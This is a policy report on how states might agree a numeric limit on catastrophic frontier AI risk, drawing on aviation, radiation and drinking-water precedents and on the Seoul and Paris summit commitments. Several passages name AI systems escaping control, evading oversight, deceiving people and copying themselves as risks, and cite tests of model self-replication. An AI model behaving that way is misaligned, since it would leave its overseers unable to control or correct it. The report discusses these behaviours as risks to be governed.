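# Proposals for an Internationally Agreed Tolerable Level of Frontier AI Risk

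## What it means for states to agree on a tolerable level of AI risk

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. A small number of companies in a few countries build them, but they could cause harm anywhere. Someone in another country could use a model to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, and a system that escaped its developers' control could spread to computers in any country. Each developer currently decides how much of this risk to accept, within any rules its government sets. Several governments, researchers and campaigners have proposed that states jointly decide how much catastrophic risk from frontier AI is too much, and hold developers everywhere to that limit. As of December 2026, no group of states has agreed on one.

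States would need to agree on who decides how much AI risk is too much, since a failure of one country's AI could harm everyone. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) pointed out that companies already make this decision implicitly. A company that releases a model might be accepting, for example, a 0.01% increase in the risk that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. They thought regulators were the most legitimate people to set the limit. A national regulator of nuclear reactors can at least claim to represent both the people who bear the risk and the people who benefit, since the public that lives with the risk also gets the electricity. No one can claim this for frontier AI, because part of the risk falls on people who have no vote in the developer's country and perhaps little share in the benefits.

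### Risk, and what it means to tolerate it

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 people comes to one expected death a year, and so does a 1 in a million chance each year of an accident that kills a million. Most people would not regard these two risks as the same, and regulators generally don't either. They tend to set a separate probability limit for each level of severity, with lower limits for bigger disasters.

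In this debate, a catastrophe is an event that kills very large numbers of people or does comparable damage to a society, with human extinction as the most extreme case. The term has no fixed minimum severity, so states would have to choose one.

Probability is harder to agree on than severity. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) distinguishes risk from uncertainty, in which nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood of a harm, its severity, or both. Much AI risk is uncertain in this sense. For example, people may know that AI systems can help with certain hacking tasks without being able to estimate how many more attacks an economy will suffer as a result.

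The vocabulary of tolerability comes largely from British nuclear safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, gives the standard account in *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). People are prepared to take an acceptable risk as it stands. They will live with a tolerable risk to secure certain benefits, provided that someone controls it properly and keeps reducing it where possible. An intolerable risk is higher still, and the operator must reduce it or stop the activity.

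For a person living near a nuclear site, ONR considers a yearly chance of death from an accident unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Most nuclear activity falls between these thresholds, where the regulator focuses on whether the operator has made the risk "as low as reasonably practicable". This means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. For accidents that would kill 100 people or more, both thresholds are ten times stricter, at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

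Apart from some legal limits on radiation doses, these lines guide the regulator's inspectors and do not bind operators, whose legal duty is to do what is reasonably practicable at every level of risk. ONR may even let a store of old radioactive waste run above the upper line while the operator works to reduce the risk, because the store cannot be switched off. According to ONR's guidance to its assessors, the accident targets came from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy statements, so people had at least a domestic forum in which to contest them. Other British industries adopted the approach, though the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator that first set it out, warned that this did not mean applying the same limits to every hazard.

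ONR does not use its numbers for sabotage or theft, reasoning that the deliberate plans of an "intelligent adversary" do not lend themselves to numerical estimates. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns terrorists and criminals, and an AI system working against its operators would arguably be an adversary too. The nuclear precedent therefore supports a numeric limit on accidents much better than one on attacks.

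### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A limit on frontier AI can be defined by compute, capability or risk. A compute threshold is a number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities". A capability threshold describes something a model can do. For chemical and biological weapons, the original threshold set by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and deploy them. A risk threshold states the probability of a harm of a given severity. Koessler and colleagues offer a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points.

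Anyone with the training records can count the FLOP used to train a model, often before training starts, but the count indicates danger only roughly. Capabilities are a better indicator but take more work to test. Whether harm follows also depends on how many people want to do damage, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. Only a risk threshold accounts for all of these factors, which is the main reason Koessler and colleagues call it more principled. It also puts different dangers into the same units, so that a company does not accidentally hold pathogens to a much looser standard than cyberattacks. Setting the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to see an inconvenient risk estimate and then decide that it is acceptable.

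The researchers' case against relying on risk thresholds is just as substantial. AI has a short record of accidents, so risk estimates depend on modelling and expert judgment, both of which are unreliable for rare and extreme events. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them. A firm limit also gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. The researchers concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, and that their main use for now was to help set capability thresholds.

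Some invented figures illustrate the procedure. Suppose the limit is an extra 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model leads to a biological attack. Suppose also that five groups a year would try to build a weapon, and that one in ten finished weapons would be released. The model may then raise each group's chance of finishing a weapon by about 1 in 5,000, since 5 × 1/10 × 1/5,000 = 1/10,000. The capability threshold is set at the test result that corresponds to that much help. If fifty groups would try, the permitted help falls to 1 in 50,000, so the threshold depends heavily on a guess about how many groups would try.

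Since 2024, developers have mostly followed the easier half of this advice. Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with published safety frameworks, and by November 2025 there were at least 12, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers still use capabilities as a stand-in for risk and rarely tie them to a stated likelihood of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a grade of 4% for how it sets a risk tolerance. The company had promised to keep risk at "appropriate" or "acceptable" levels without defining either word.

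Anthropic's weapons threshold shows what can go wrong when a capability threshold isn't tied to a stated level of risk. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) recounts that in April 2026 the company acknowledged that a new model already met the threshold's wording "under a very literal reading", but maintained that the model did not pose the level of risk the threshold was meant to capture. In May it rewrote the threshold. Anthropic may well have been right about the model, but without a stated level of risk to compare against, outsiders could hardly tell whether the company had corrected the threshold or loosened it. Governments have changed their thresholds as well. In 2025 the US government revoked an order that had required developers to report models above a compute threshold. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for each company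 to define its own risk tiers.

Methods for estimating risk have improved more than the thresholds have. Researchers now break an attack into steps, estimate each step with and without AI help, and combine the results. Some use language models in place of human experts. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the language model first infers what an AI model that passes a given test could do, then estimates the probabilities. For one ransomware scenario, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) reports that such probability estimates came within 6% of the human experts' on average, while estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. This is real progress, but ransomware already has a long record, and the results offer little evidence about events that have never happened.

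### What a limit has to specify

If states agreed only that the risk of an AI catastrophe must stay below 1 in 10,000, their agreement could be interpreted in many ways.

An agreed risk level does not by itself specify which harms count. Deaths are easier to count than economic damage or the collapse of public institutions, and applying a limit to each kind of disaster separately allows much more total risk than applying the same limit to all of them together. American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, close to the earlier total of 90 in a million. Nobody has settled how to combine the risks from AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that companies judge each danger separately, and that it remains unclear whether one intolerable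 risk should make a whole model intolerable.

The sentence doesn't specify a time period either. A one-year period would suit company planning, but it would miss the harm if a group needed several years to turn a model's advice into a biological weapon. The territory is easier to define because a limit on AI probably has to cover the whole world, whereas American nuclear rules consider individual risk within 1 mile of a plant and societal risk within 50 miles.

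The total risk that a limit allows depends on whether it applies to each model or to the world as a whole. If the limit were a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year for each model, 20 models could each meet it and together expose the world to a risk of about 1 in 500 a year, or about 1 in 50 over a decade, assuming the chances were independent. A limit for the whole world avoids this problem, but someone would then have to divide the allowance among companies and countries, which would mean negotiating who gets to build models.

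States would also have to agree on which harms to attribute to AI. Lawyers ask whether a harm would have happened without the model, but that test alone would include remote effects such as harm to workers whom AI displaces. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to some baseline. Some choices of baseline can make this limit meaningless. If each company compares its new model with the models already on the market, each can truthfully report a small increase while the total risk keeps rising. A limit on marginal risk alone would allow this to continue indefinitely, so an agreement between states would need either a fixed baseline or a cap on total risk.

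States must also specify whether the limit applies to risk before safeguards (inherent risk) or after them (residual risk). Residual risk is the risk people would actually face, but it depends on safeguards that users can sometimes bypass and that anyone who steals the model can remove. The EU's code therefore calls for companies to include a safety margin to allow for weak tests and failed safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often omit this margin.

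Finally, someone has to judge whether a developer is under the limit. In British nuclear safety, the operator makes the safety case and the regulator challenges it. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and having each estimate only one step of a scenario, which makes it harder to steer the overall estimate. Competent and independent testers can still disagree. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China found that models from Meta and Alibaba had passed a red line on copying themselves. Bello reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had. Two states relying on different laboratories could each believe they were keeping an agreement and accuse the other of breaking it.

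### Declarations, standards and treaties

States could write a limit into several kinds of document. The quickest is a political declaration, which leaders sign and no court enforces. On 9 November 2026 the leaders of nine states, among them Britain, France, Japan and Canada, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) together with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories called the opportunities and risks of frontier models "inherently global" and committed to a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, but they did not set a level of risk for the framework to enforce. In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024, governments had already promised to identify thresholds.

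A technical standard specifies what engineers should measure and what counts as a pass. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying high-risk AI systems statistically, separates choosing the acceptable failure rate, which is a public authority's job, from turning that rate into requirements, which is the job of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to the proposal, no major jurisdiction has set such a rate, and current AI standards deal almost entirely with process. A company can satisfy a process standard by having a procedure for assessing risk, however large the risk is.

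A treaty binds the states that ratify it and can provide for inspections. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines, which treat some risks as categorically intolerable. Campaigners for AI red lines want similar prohibitions. A treaty that stated a probability would also need an agreed way to calculate whether a party had exceeded it, which those bans do not require. States could set the level in the treaty and put the method in a standard that experts revise as estimation improves. British nuclear law already works in roughly this way, with a general duty in statute and most of the numbers in guidance.

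In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the office of the President of Finland published in September, some leaders urged UN members to explore an institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", but they named no threshold. As Bello objects, states cannot act together on a threshold unless they have defined it together and know that someone has crossed it.

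## Numeric risk levels in aviation, radiation protection and drinking water

States already share numeric limits or targets for several kinds of risk. Airlines around the world fly under a common target for mid-air collisions, most countries set the same yearly limit on the public's radiation exposure, and many base their drinking-water standards on the same lifetime risk of cancer. These are some of the closest models for a shared limit on AI risk. None is a treaty that sets one maximum probability for all states, and states keep much more freedom in some of these fields than in others.

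### Aviation: 5 fatal accidents in a billion flight hours

From the 1960s, airliners above 29,000 feet had to fly at least 2,000 feet above or below one another, because altimeters that work by air pressure lose accuracy at height. The fuel shortages of the 1970s gave governments a reason to halve the gap, since more aircraft could then fly at fuel-efficient heights. Earlier attempts to show whether this was safe had failed mainly because nobody had a clear method of assessing the risk, according to the *Manual on a 300 m (1 000 ft) Vertical Separation Minimum* (2012) from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation. In 1982 eight states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began studies to estimate the collision risk at 1,000 feet and decide how much risk was tolerable.

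The states' main method was to take worldwide accident records, project them forward to about the year 2000 assuming some improvement in safety, and assign a share of the remaining risk to collisions caused by height errors. Another method was to calculate how many years would pass between collisions at a given target, and adjust the target until the interval seemed acceptable. The results ranged from 1 to 10 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Within that range, the states agreed on 2.5 as the figure for judging whether the change was feasible. ICAO calls such a figure a target level of safety.

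The figure of 2.5 covered only height-keeping errors by the aircraft's own equipment. In March 1997 the North Atlantic became the first region to use 1,000 feet of vertical separation. Its planners thought that human mistakes and emergencies deserved at least as much attention, so they added an overall target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for loss of vertical separation from any cause. Other regions then used the same figure. ICAO counts a collision as two accidents, so the target is equivalent to one collision in 400 million flight hours. At the Pacific's current traffic of about 3.8 million hours a year, a region exactly on target would average about one collision a century, so nobody can check compliance by counting collisions.

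Engineers therefore converted the target into something they could measure. They assumed that an aircraft would pass 2.5 oncoming aircraft an hour at the next flight level, and that 5.8% of these would pass directly above or below it. This gives 0.145 such passes an hour. If the chance that two aircraft have lost their 1,000 feet of separation is at most 1.7 in 100 million, the risk is at most 0.145 × 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. From this they worked out how accurately aircraft must hold their height. For example, fewer than 2 in 1,000 height errors may exceed 300 feet, and fewer than 3.5 in a million may exceed 500 feet. Technical bodies then wrote equipment standards to match.

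Koessler and colleagues recommend much the same procedure for AI, with a model's test results in place of height errors. The aviation engineers had the advantage of knowing how often aircraft pass each other. Their collision model also gave counterintuitive results. For instance, more accurate navigation increases the risk, because two aircraft that keep precisely to the same track will collide if they are ever at the same height.

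The numeric target is less binding than the duties that accompany it. ICAO's *Guidance Material for the Continued Safety Monitoring of the Asia-Pacific RVSM Airspace* (2026) explains that the annexes to the international aviation convention are in effect regulatory requirements for every member state, unless it notifies ICAO of a difference. Under the annexes, states must approve aircraft for reduced separation, make sure that operators take part in monitoring, and act when an aircraft falls short. The target appears in a manual, which is only guidance, and each region sets its overall target by agreement. States may also admit an unapproved aircraft if controllers keep it 2,000 feet from the others, as the old rule required.

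Regional monitoring agencies check the result. They measure aircraft's true heights with ground stations, satellite positioning units on board or the aircraft's own broadcasts, and they collect reports of aircraft that strayed 300 feet or more from the height controllers had assigned or agreed. Each year they use this information to estimate the collision risk. The agencies cannot punish anyone, but they report an offending aircraft or airline to the state responsible for it, which can suspend or withdraw the approval.

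A region's airspace can stay open even when its risk is above the target. ICAO's *2025 Asia Pacific Consolidated Safety Report* (2026) put the Pacific's overall risk at 15.53 in a billion for 2024, three times the target, and at 5.67 for 2025. The aircraft's own height-keeping accounted for only 0.22 of that 5.67. Most of the risk arose on the busy routes between Hawaii and the North American mainland, where controllers sometimes gave the next control centre the wrong details about an aircraft. According to ICAO's *Report of the Thirty-First Meeting* (2026), a tool that warns controllers of the resulting conflicts had helped, and a new control system was due to be in full use in 2027. Under the manual, a region above its target should find the causes and try to reduce the risk. A limit above which AI development had to stop would be much stricter than this.

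The estimates depend on how fully deviations are reported. In 2025 aircraft spent 319 hours in North Korean airspace at the relevant heights. North Korea reported no deviations, so the official estimate of its risk was zero and it met the target. But 319 hours without a report is almost no evidence about a rate of 5 in a billion. There was one report for every 2,092 flight hours in South Korean airspace and one for every 46,259 in Southeast Asia. South Korean airspace seems unlikely to have been 22 times as dangerous, and the monitoring agencies treat a higher reporting rate as a sign of a better safety culture.

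China and South Korea have partly remedied this with a new arrangement in which the control centres at Shanghai and Incheon compare their records of aircraft that cross between them. For 2025, Incheon confirmed 24 of the 36 deviations at these heights that Shanghai had reported, and Shanghai confirmed 29 of Incheon's 37. This works because both centres deal with the same aircraft. A government would find it harder to confirm an incident inside another country's AI laboratory, because it would usually have no record of its own to compare.

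Another well-known aviation figure, 1 in a billion per flight hour, applies to the design of an aircraft rather than the distance between aircraft. *AMJ 25.1309*, older European guidance, gives the data behind it. About one serious accident happened per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about 10% of these, or one per 10 million flight hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes how British regulators got from that rate to 1 in a billion. They found it impractical to add up every hazard on an aircraft, so they assumed that it had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and allowed each a hundredth of the total. The regulators chose 100 for convenience, and an aircraft with 200 such failure conditions, each just meeting the limit, would have twice the total risk they intended.

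The FAA's guidance is voluntary, since manufacturers may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying regulation. Under the guidance, the figures are not targets for the accident rate, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. The calculation also depends on what the manufacturer discloses. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan cite the two Boeing crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed more than 300 people. Boeing had not given regulators or pilots critical information about the risks of an automated flight control feature. Regulators of frontier AI would also depend on developers' disclosures, probably to a greater degree.

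### Radiation: 1 millisievert a year

In radiation protection, states share a limit on dose, and the risk has to be calculated from it. Dose is measured in sieverts, which weight the energy that radiation deposits in the body by how much biological harm it does. People receive an average of about 2.4 millisieverts (mSv, thousandths of a sievert) a year from natural sources. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of experts, recommends that planned activities such as running a nuclear plant add no more than 1 mSv a year to the dose of any member of the public. The limit excludes natural radiation and patients' doses from medical treatment.

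In its 2007 recommendations, the ICRP judged a figure of about a 5% risk of death per sievert suitable for protection purposes. One millisievert is 0.001 sievert, so the limit corresponds to a risk of 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. This is the chance that a single year's exposure at the limit will kill the person, usually through a cancer that appears many years later. It is half the yearly risk that ONR treats as unacceptable for nuclear accidents. Someone who received the full dose every year for 70 years would run a total risk of about 1 in 290, though hardly anyone receives close to that much.

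The 5% comes largely from studies of the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, many of whom received far more than 1 mSv at once. To apply their cancer rates to small doses, the ICRP assumes that the risk falls in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero, and it halves the estimate because small or slow doses seem to do less damage. Scientists still disagree about whether this holds for doses as low as the limit, but the ICRP treats it as a prudent assumption, and governments have used the number for decades. This precedent is encouraging for AI because it suggests that states can share a number without agreeing on all the science, although in this case they had solid data at high doses to extrapolate from.

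In 1977 the ICRP suggested that a yearly risk of between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 would probably be acceptable to members of the public. It set the public dose limit at 5 mSv a year, expecting average doses to stay far below it. New analyses of atomic bomb survivors then raised the estimated risk per sievert several times over, and by 1990 the limit was 1 mSv. The ICRP also considered natural radiation in choosing this figure. Natural sources deliver about 1 mSv a year, and at least twice as much in some places, excluding radon, a radioactive gas whose level varies greatly from house to house. A person exposed at the limit therefore faces an added risk comparable to one they already live with. Frontier AI has no natural background level to use for such a comparison.

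The ICRP cannot make binding rules, and its 1 mSv limit became law in stages. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and seven other international bodies included the limit in their Basic Safety Standards, most recently in 2014. These standards bind the IAEA and the states that receive its assistance. Behrens and Özcan note that many IAEA standards are not legally binding and leave the details of risk thresholds to national authorities. By their account, the United States requires the risk of reactor core damage to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor, and France sets a limit ten times lower. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires its parties to keep people's exposure within the limits set by their own law, but doesn't give a figure. European Union law binds member states to the 1 mSv limit.

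A state outside the EU can depart from the ICRP's recommended limits. The United States limits public exposure to 1 mSv a year, but its nuclear regulator can authorise a licence holder to expose people to up to 5 mSv. Its yearly limit for workers is still 50 mSv, whereas the ICRP recommends an average of 20 mSv. The ordinary limit also does not apply in emergencies. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Japan evacuated areas where people were likely to receive more than 20 mSv in a year, the bottom of the range the ICRP recommends for emergencies.

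As with ONR's limits, operators must do more than stay just below 1 mSv. The ICRP also asks them to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable, and national laws generally include this duty. Regulators set lower caps for single sources so that several facilities together do not exceed a person's limit. Britain's cap for a new source is 0.3 mSv a year. The regulator thus divides each person's limit among the sources, much as someone would have to divide a worldwide limit on AI risk among developers. Operators measure what they release and estimate the dose to the people most exposed, and regulators can check this with their own samples of air, water and food.

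### Drinking water: one extra cancer in 100,000 lifetimes

The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes drinking water guidelines that governments use in writing their own standards. Toxicologists usually assume that no dose of a chemical that causes cancer by damaging DNA is entirely safe, so WHO had to choose a level of risk. For each such chemical, it normally sets the guideline at the concentration that would cause at most one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people who drank the water for 70 years. The estimate is an upper bound, so the true risk is probably lower. Water that contained several of these chemicals at their guideline levels could carry a higher total risk.

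Cancer risk is a poor measure of the harm from germs in water, so WHO also sets a limit in healthy years of life lost. People lose healthy years by dying early or living with illness, and milder illness counts for less. WHO's reference level is a millionth of a healthy year per person per year, so a city of a million people could lose one healthy year annually. This is roughly consistent with WHO's cancer target, a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000. That is about 1 in 7 million a year, and if each cancer takes away about seven healthy years, the average loss is a millionth of a year per person. For a mild form of diarrhoea that very rarely kills, the same reference level allows about a 1 in 1,000 chance of illness each year. States could use this approach to limit several kinds of AI harm together, but they would have to decide how to weigh harms such as the collapse of a government against deaths.

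WHO's guideline for arsenic, which causes cancers of the skin, bladder and lung, is the best-known exception to its own risk target. In 1993 WHO lowered the guideline from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre. It estimated the lifetime risk of skin cancer at the new level as 6 in 10,000, which is 60 times the usual target. Meeting the target would have required a guideline of about 0.17 micrograms per litre, which ordinary laboratories could not reliably measure and most waterworks could not achieve. WHO called the new value provisional and has kept it, citing these limits on measurement and treatment.

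National limits for arsenic in drinking water differ by a factor of ten. Denmark allows 5 micrograms per litre, half the European Union's maximum. The United States lowered its limit from 50 to 10 in 2006. Its environmental regulator had concluded that large water systems could feasibly reach 3, but that the benefits of going below 10 did not justify the cost. Bangladesh has kept its limit at 50. Many of its people drink from shallow wells that aid agencies and the government promoted to replace ponds and rivers full of germs, and a stricter limit would make many more of these wells unacceptable before people had another safe source.

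WHO's drinking-water guidelines are advisory, and it expects governments to adapt them to local conditions and resources, including by choosing a cancer risk ten times higher or lower than its own. National authorities test the water, and WHO has no power to inspect it. Other states have little reason to object to a country's weaker arsenic limit, because it mostly harms that country's own residents. An aircraft with a faulty altimeter endangers passengers from anywhere, which helps explain why aviation has a common target and controls who may enter the airspace. The risks of frontier AI also cross borders, like those of aviation.

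### The conditions that made these numbers possible

Behrens and Özcan compared frontier AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation for the International Center for Future Generations, a think tank. They found that in all four sectors, public authorities decide what level of risk is acceptable and companies must prove that they meet it. They describe the current arrangement in AI as the reverse, with states testing models only if the developers agree. They recommend the other sectors' division of responsibility for AI, but concede that no other sector resembles advanced AI in all its key features. Those differences matter more for choosing a numeric risk level than for deciding who sets it and who must prove compliance.

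The aviation and radiation numbers began with records of harm. Regulators knew that about one serious accident happened per million flight hours, and they had followed the health of bomb survivors for decades. Frontier AI has caused no catastrophe from which anyone could calculate a rate. It also changes faster than what the older numbers covered. The aviation studies began in 1982, fifteen years before the first flights with reduced separation, and altimeters changed little enough in that time for the results to remain useful. AI developers often replace their best model within months. Ziosi and colleagues attribute the lack of a stable scientific consensus on frontier AI to this pace, and note that most AI risk management standards date from before such systems existed.

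Near misses can help estimate the risk of rare disasters. The Asia-Pacific agencies received 960 reports of large height deviations for 2025 and used the collision model to convert these into a yearly risk. AI developers and governments could also collect reports of incidents, such as a model evading its safeguards or helping someone with part of an attack. However, they have no comparable way to convert these into a yearly risk. Geometry and traffic data show roughly how often an aircraft at the wrong height will meet another one, but nobody knows how many lesser AI incidents to expect for each catastrophe, or whether the lesser incidents would come first.

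Society can also survive a mistake in one of the older risk levels. A collision between two full airliners could kill several hundred people, and the authorities would then investigate and change the rules. The risk in Pacific airspace was three times its target for a year, and there was time to correct the problem. The ICRP cut its dose limit for the public to a fifth of the previous value when evidence suggested that radiation was more harmful than it had assumed. States could revise a limit on AI in the same way if it covered damage from cyberattacks, which happen often and can be counted. But if the limit covered human extinction, they could not learn from the event itself.

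States also had a strong common interest in aviation's standard. Reduced separation between aircraft saved fuel and made room for more flights, which benefited every country whose airlines used the airspace. An airline could get the full benefit only if its aircraft met the standard, and under ICAO's rules an approval for one region generally holds in the others. With dose limits and water standards, a state's own public gets most of the benefit even if its neighbours do nothing. Both incentives are weaker for restraint in AI. A state that held its developers back would bear the burden itself, while the safety it gained would depend on what other states' developers did. Governments could recreate some of aviation's incentive by admitting only approved models to their markets, but this would not stop a developer from training a dangerous model and using it internally.

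Deliberate interference, which ONR leaves out of its numbers, is also hard to include in aviation's. Jamming and false satellite signals increasingly disrupt aircraft navigation and affect both the height measurements and the collision estimates that the target depends on. The Asia-Pacific agencies introduced a separate category for reporting such events in 2026, and were still working out the reporting criteria and what the events meant for the risk assessments.

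States could adopt much of aviation's system before they had a comparable numeric limit. They could require approval for the most capable models, have developers report incidents to a common agency, and compare what each of them knew about the same incident, as Shanghai and Incheon do. The reports might eventually provide the data for a numeric limit on the more frequent and less severe harms. For the worst harms, states would have to choose a limit without a record of past incidents to base it on.

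## Summit declarations from Seoul to the proposed Manchester Compact

In May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union announced that they would identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI become severe. This is the only time states have agreed to set such thresholds together. They hoped to have proposals before the next AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, but governments presented no joint proposal there. Britain now wants the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a compact on AI safety in 2027. The British plan is about keeping humans in control of AI and does not yet include a level of risk.

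### The promise made at Seoul

The summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and develop policies based on those risks, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration set no limit on risk, and the summit's main results were institutions. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and the summit won support for a scientific panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the Carnegie Endowment (2023) thought could be a first step toward a permanent scientific body. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, credits the panel with building knowledge and consensus about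 the risks.

Six months later, governments met again, this time in Seoul, and issued two main texts. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May 2024, which supports cooperation between safety institutes but does not mention thresholds. Ministers from a larger group of countries made the promise on thresholds the next day, in the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Both texts are in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

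The ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics "to identify thresholds at which the level of risk posed by" frontier AI would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They would also define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This wording committed them to very little, because a government could keep its word by discussing proposals and adopting none, and the ministers assigned nobody to write them. The British government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, made a stronger claim, that countries had agreed for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds". The ministers' sentence doesn't contain the word "shared", although they would have had little need to collaborate if each country had meant to set its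 own thresholds.

The ministers named two kinds of severe risk. A model might "meaningfully assist" terrorists or other non-state groups in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The ministers did not include cyberattacks. They also did not say how much help counts as meaningful, so two governments could test the same model and disagree about whether it had reached the threshold. Anthropic later had a similar problem with the words "significantly help".

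The ministers listed many factors that assessors might consider, including a model's capabilities and tendencies, its safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and how widely people use it. Their approach is closer to a risk threshold than to a pure capability threshold. But they did not mention probabilities, or say how many deaths or how much damage would make a risk severe.

A threshold of the kind they described would also have left open how much risk is tolerable. "Severe absent appropriate mitigations" refers to the risk before safeguards, so a government would know that a model over the threshold needed safeguards, but not how much risk could remain once they were added. Suppose a model could help a novice make a pathogen, and its developer added filters that stopped 99% of dangerous requests. The model would be over the Seoul threshold and the developer would have responded, but the threshold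 would not settle whether the public should tolerate the remaining 1%.

On 21 May, 16 developers promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. They also promised to explain how they chose these thresholds and to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit. If a company could not keep a model's risk below its own threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's press release that companies would establish the thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, and countries would set the thresholds at which risks become severe.

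In the industries that Behrens and Özcan studied, by contrast, public authorities decide how much risk is acceptable. The Seoul arrangement left this to the companies but limited their discretion somewhat. Their thresholds were supposed to consider advice from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and to align with relevant international agreements those governments had joined. If states had agreed on a tolerable level, the companies would already have promised to respect it, but no such agreement existed, and the commitments were voluntary.

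China's government attended the Seoul summit in person and joined the discussions on safety, but did not sign the Ministerial Statement. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed the companies' commitments. For a while, Zhipu and American companies had made the same promise about intolerable risk, but only the US government, not China's, had promised to work on thresholds.

### Paris and New Delhi

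By the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, the United States had a new president and the French hosts had renamed the event the AI Action Summit. About 60 countries, including China, France and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. They did not mention thresholds or set a new deadline for them.

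The United States and Britain declined to sign, for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation of AI. The British government said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The declaration contained no threshold, so neither government needed to refuse in order to avoid one.

The companies did better than the governments, at least in producing documents. Most of the 16 had published frameworks by the time of the summit, several only days before, though some had published nothing. Each company had a defined document to write and could do so alone, whereas the governments had to agree with one another and had no body to draft a text for them. A group of researchers and civil society organisations had prepared thresholds for the Paris summit, but no government proposed them to other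 states for signing.

The most substantial discussion of thresholds at Paris was a workshop that Britain's AI Security Institute held with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It brought together people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers, researchers and officials from the EU's AI Office. The participants could not make commitments for any government, but their disagreements help explain why ministers had found the Seoul promise hard to keep.

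Participants began with aviation's design limit of one in a billion per flight hour, which the organisers' account takes from Koessler and colleagues. They saw two obstacles to setting a similar number for AI. Frontier systems are new and keep changing, so there is little data on past incidents. They are also general-purpose, so nobody can list everything users will try. An engineer can list most of the ways a flight control can fail because it has one job, but the same language model might write a school essay, find a flaw in a bank's software and explain a chemical process.

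Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit on how often reactors could release radioactive material, with lower frequencies for larger releases. Britain's first nuclear power station had opened only eleven years earlier, and there had been far too few serious accidents to calculate a rate. But engineers could estimate how often pumps, valves and electrical supplies failed, and work out how often several would fail together. AI researchers now break attacks into steps in a similar way, though with much less data on each step. The nuclear precedent shows that states can discuss a limit without waiting for a long record of disasters, but it is a weaker reason to trust any particular number.

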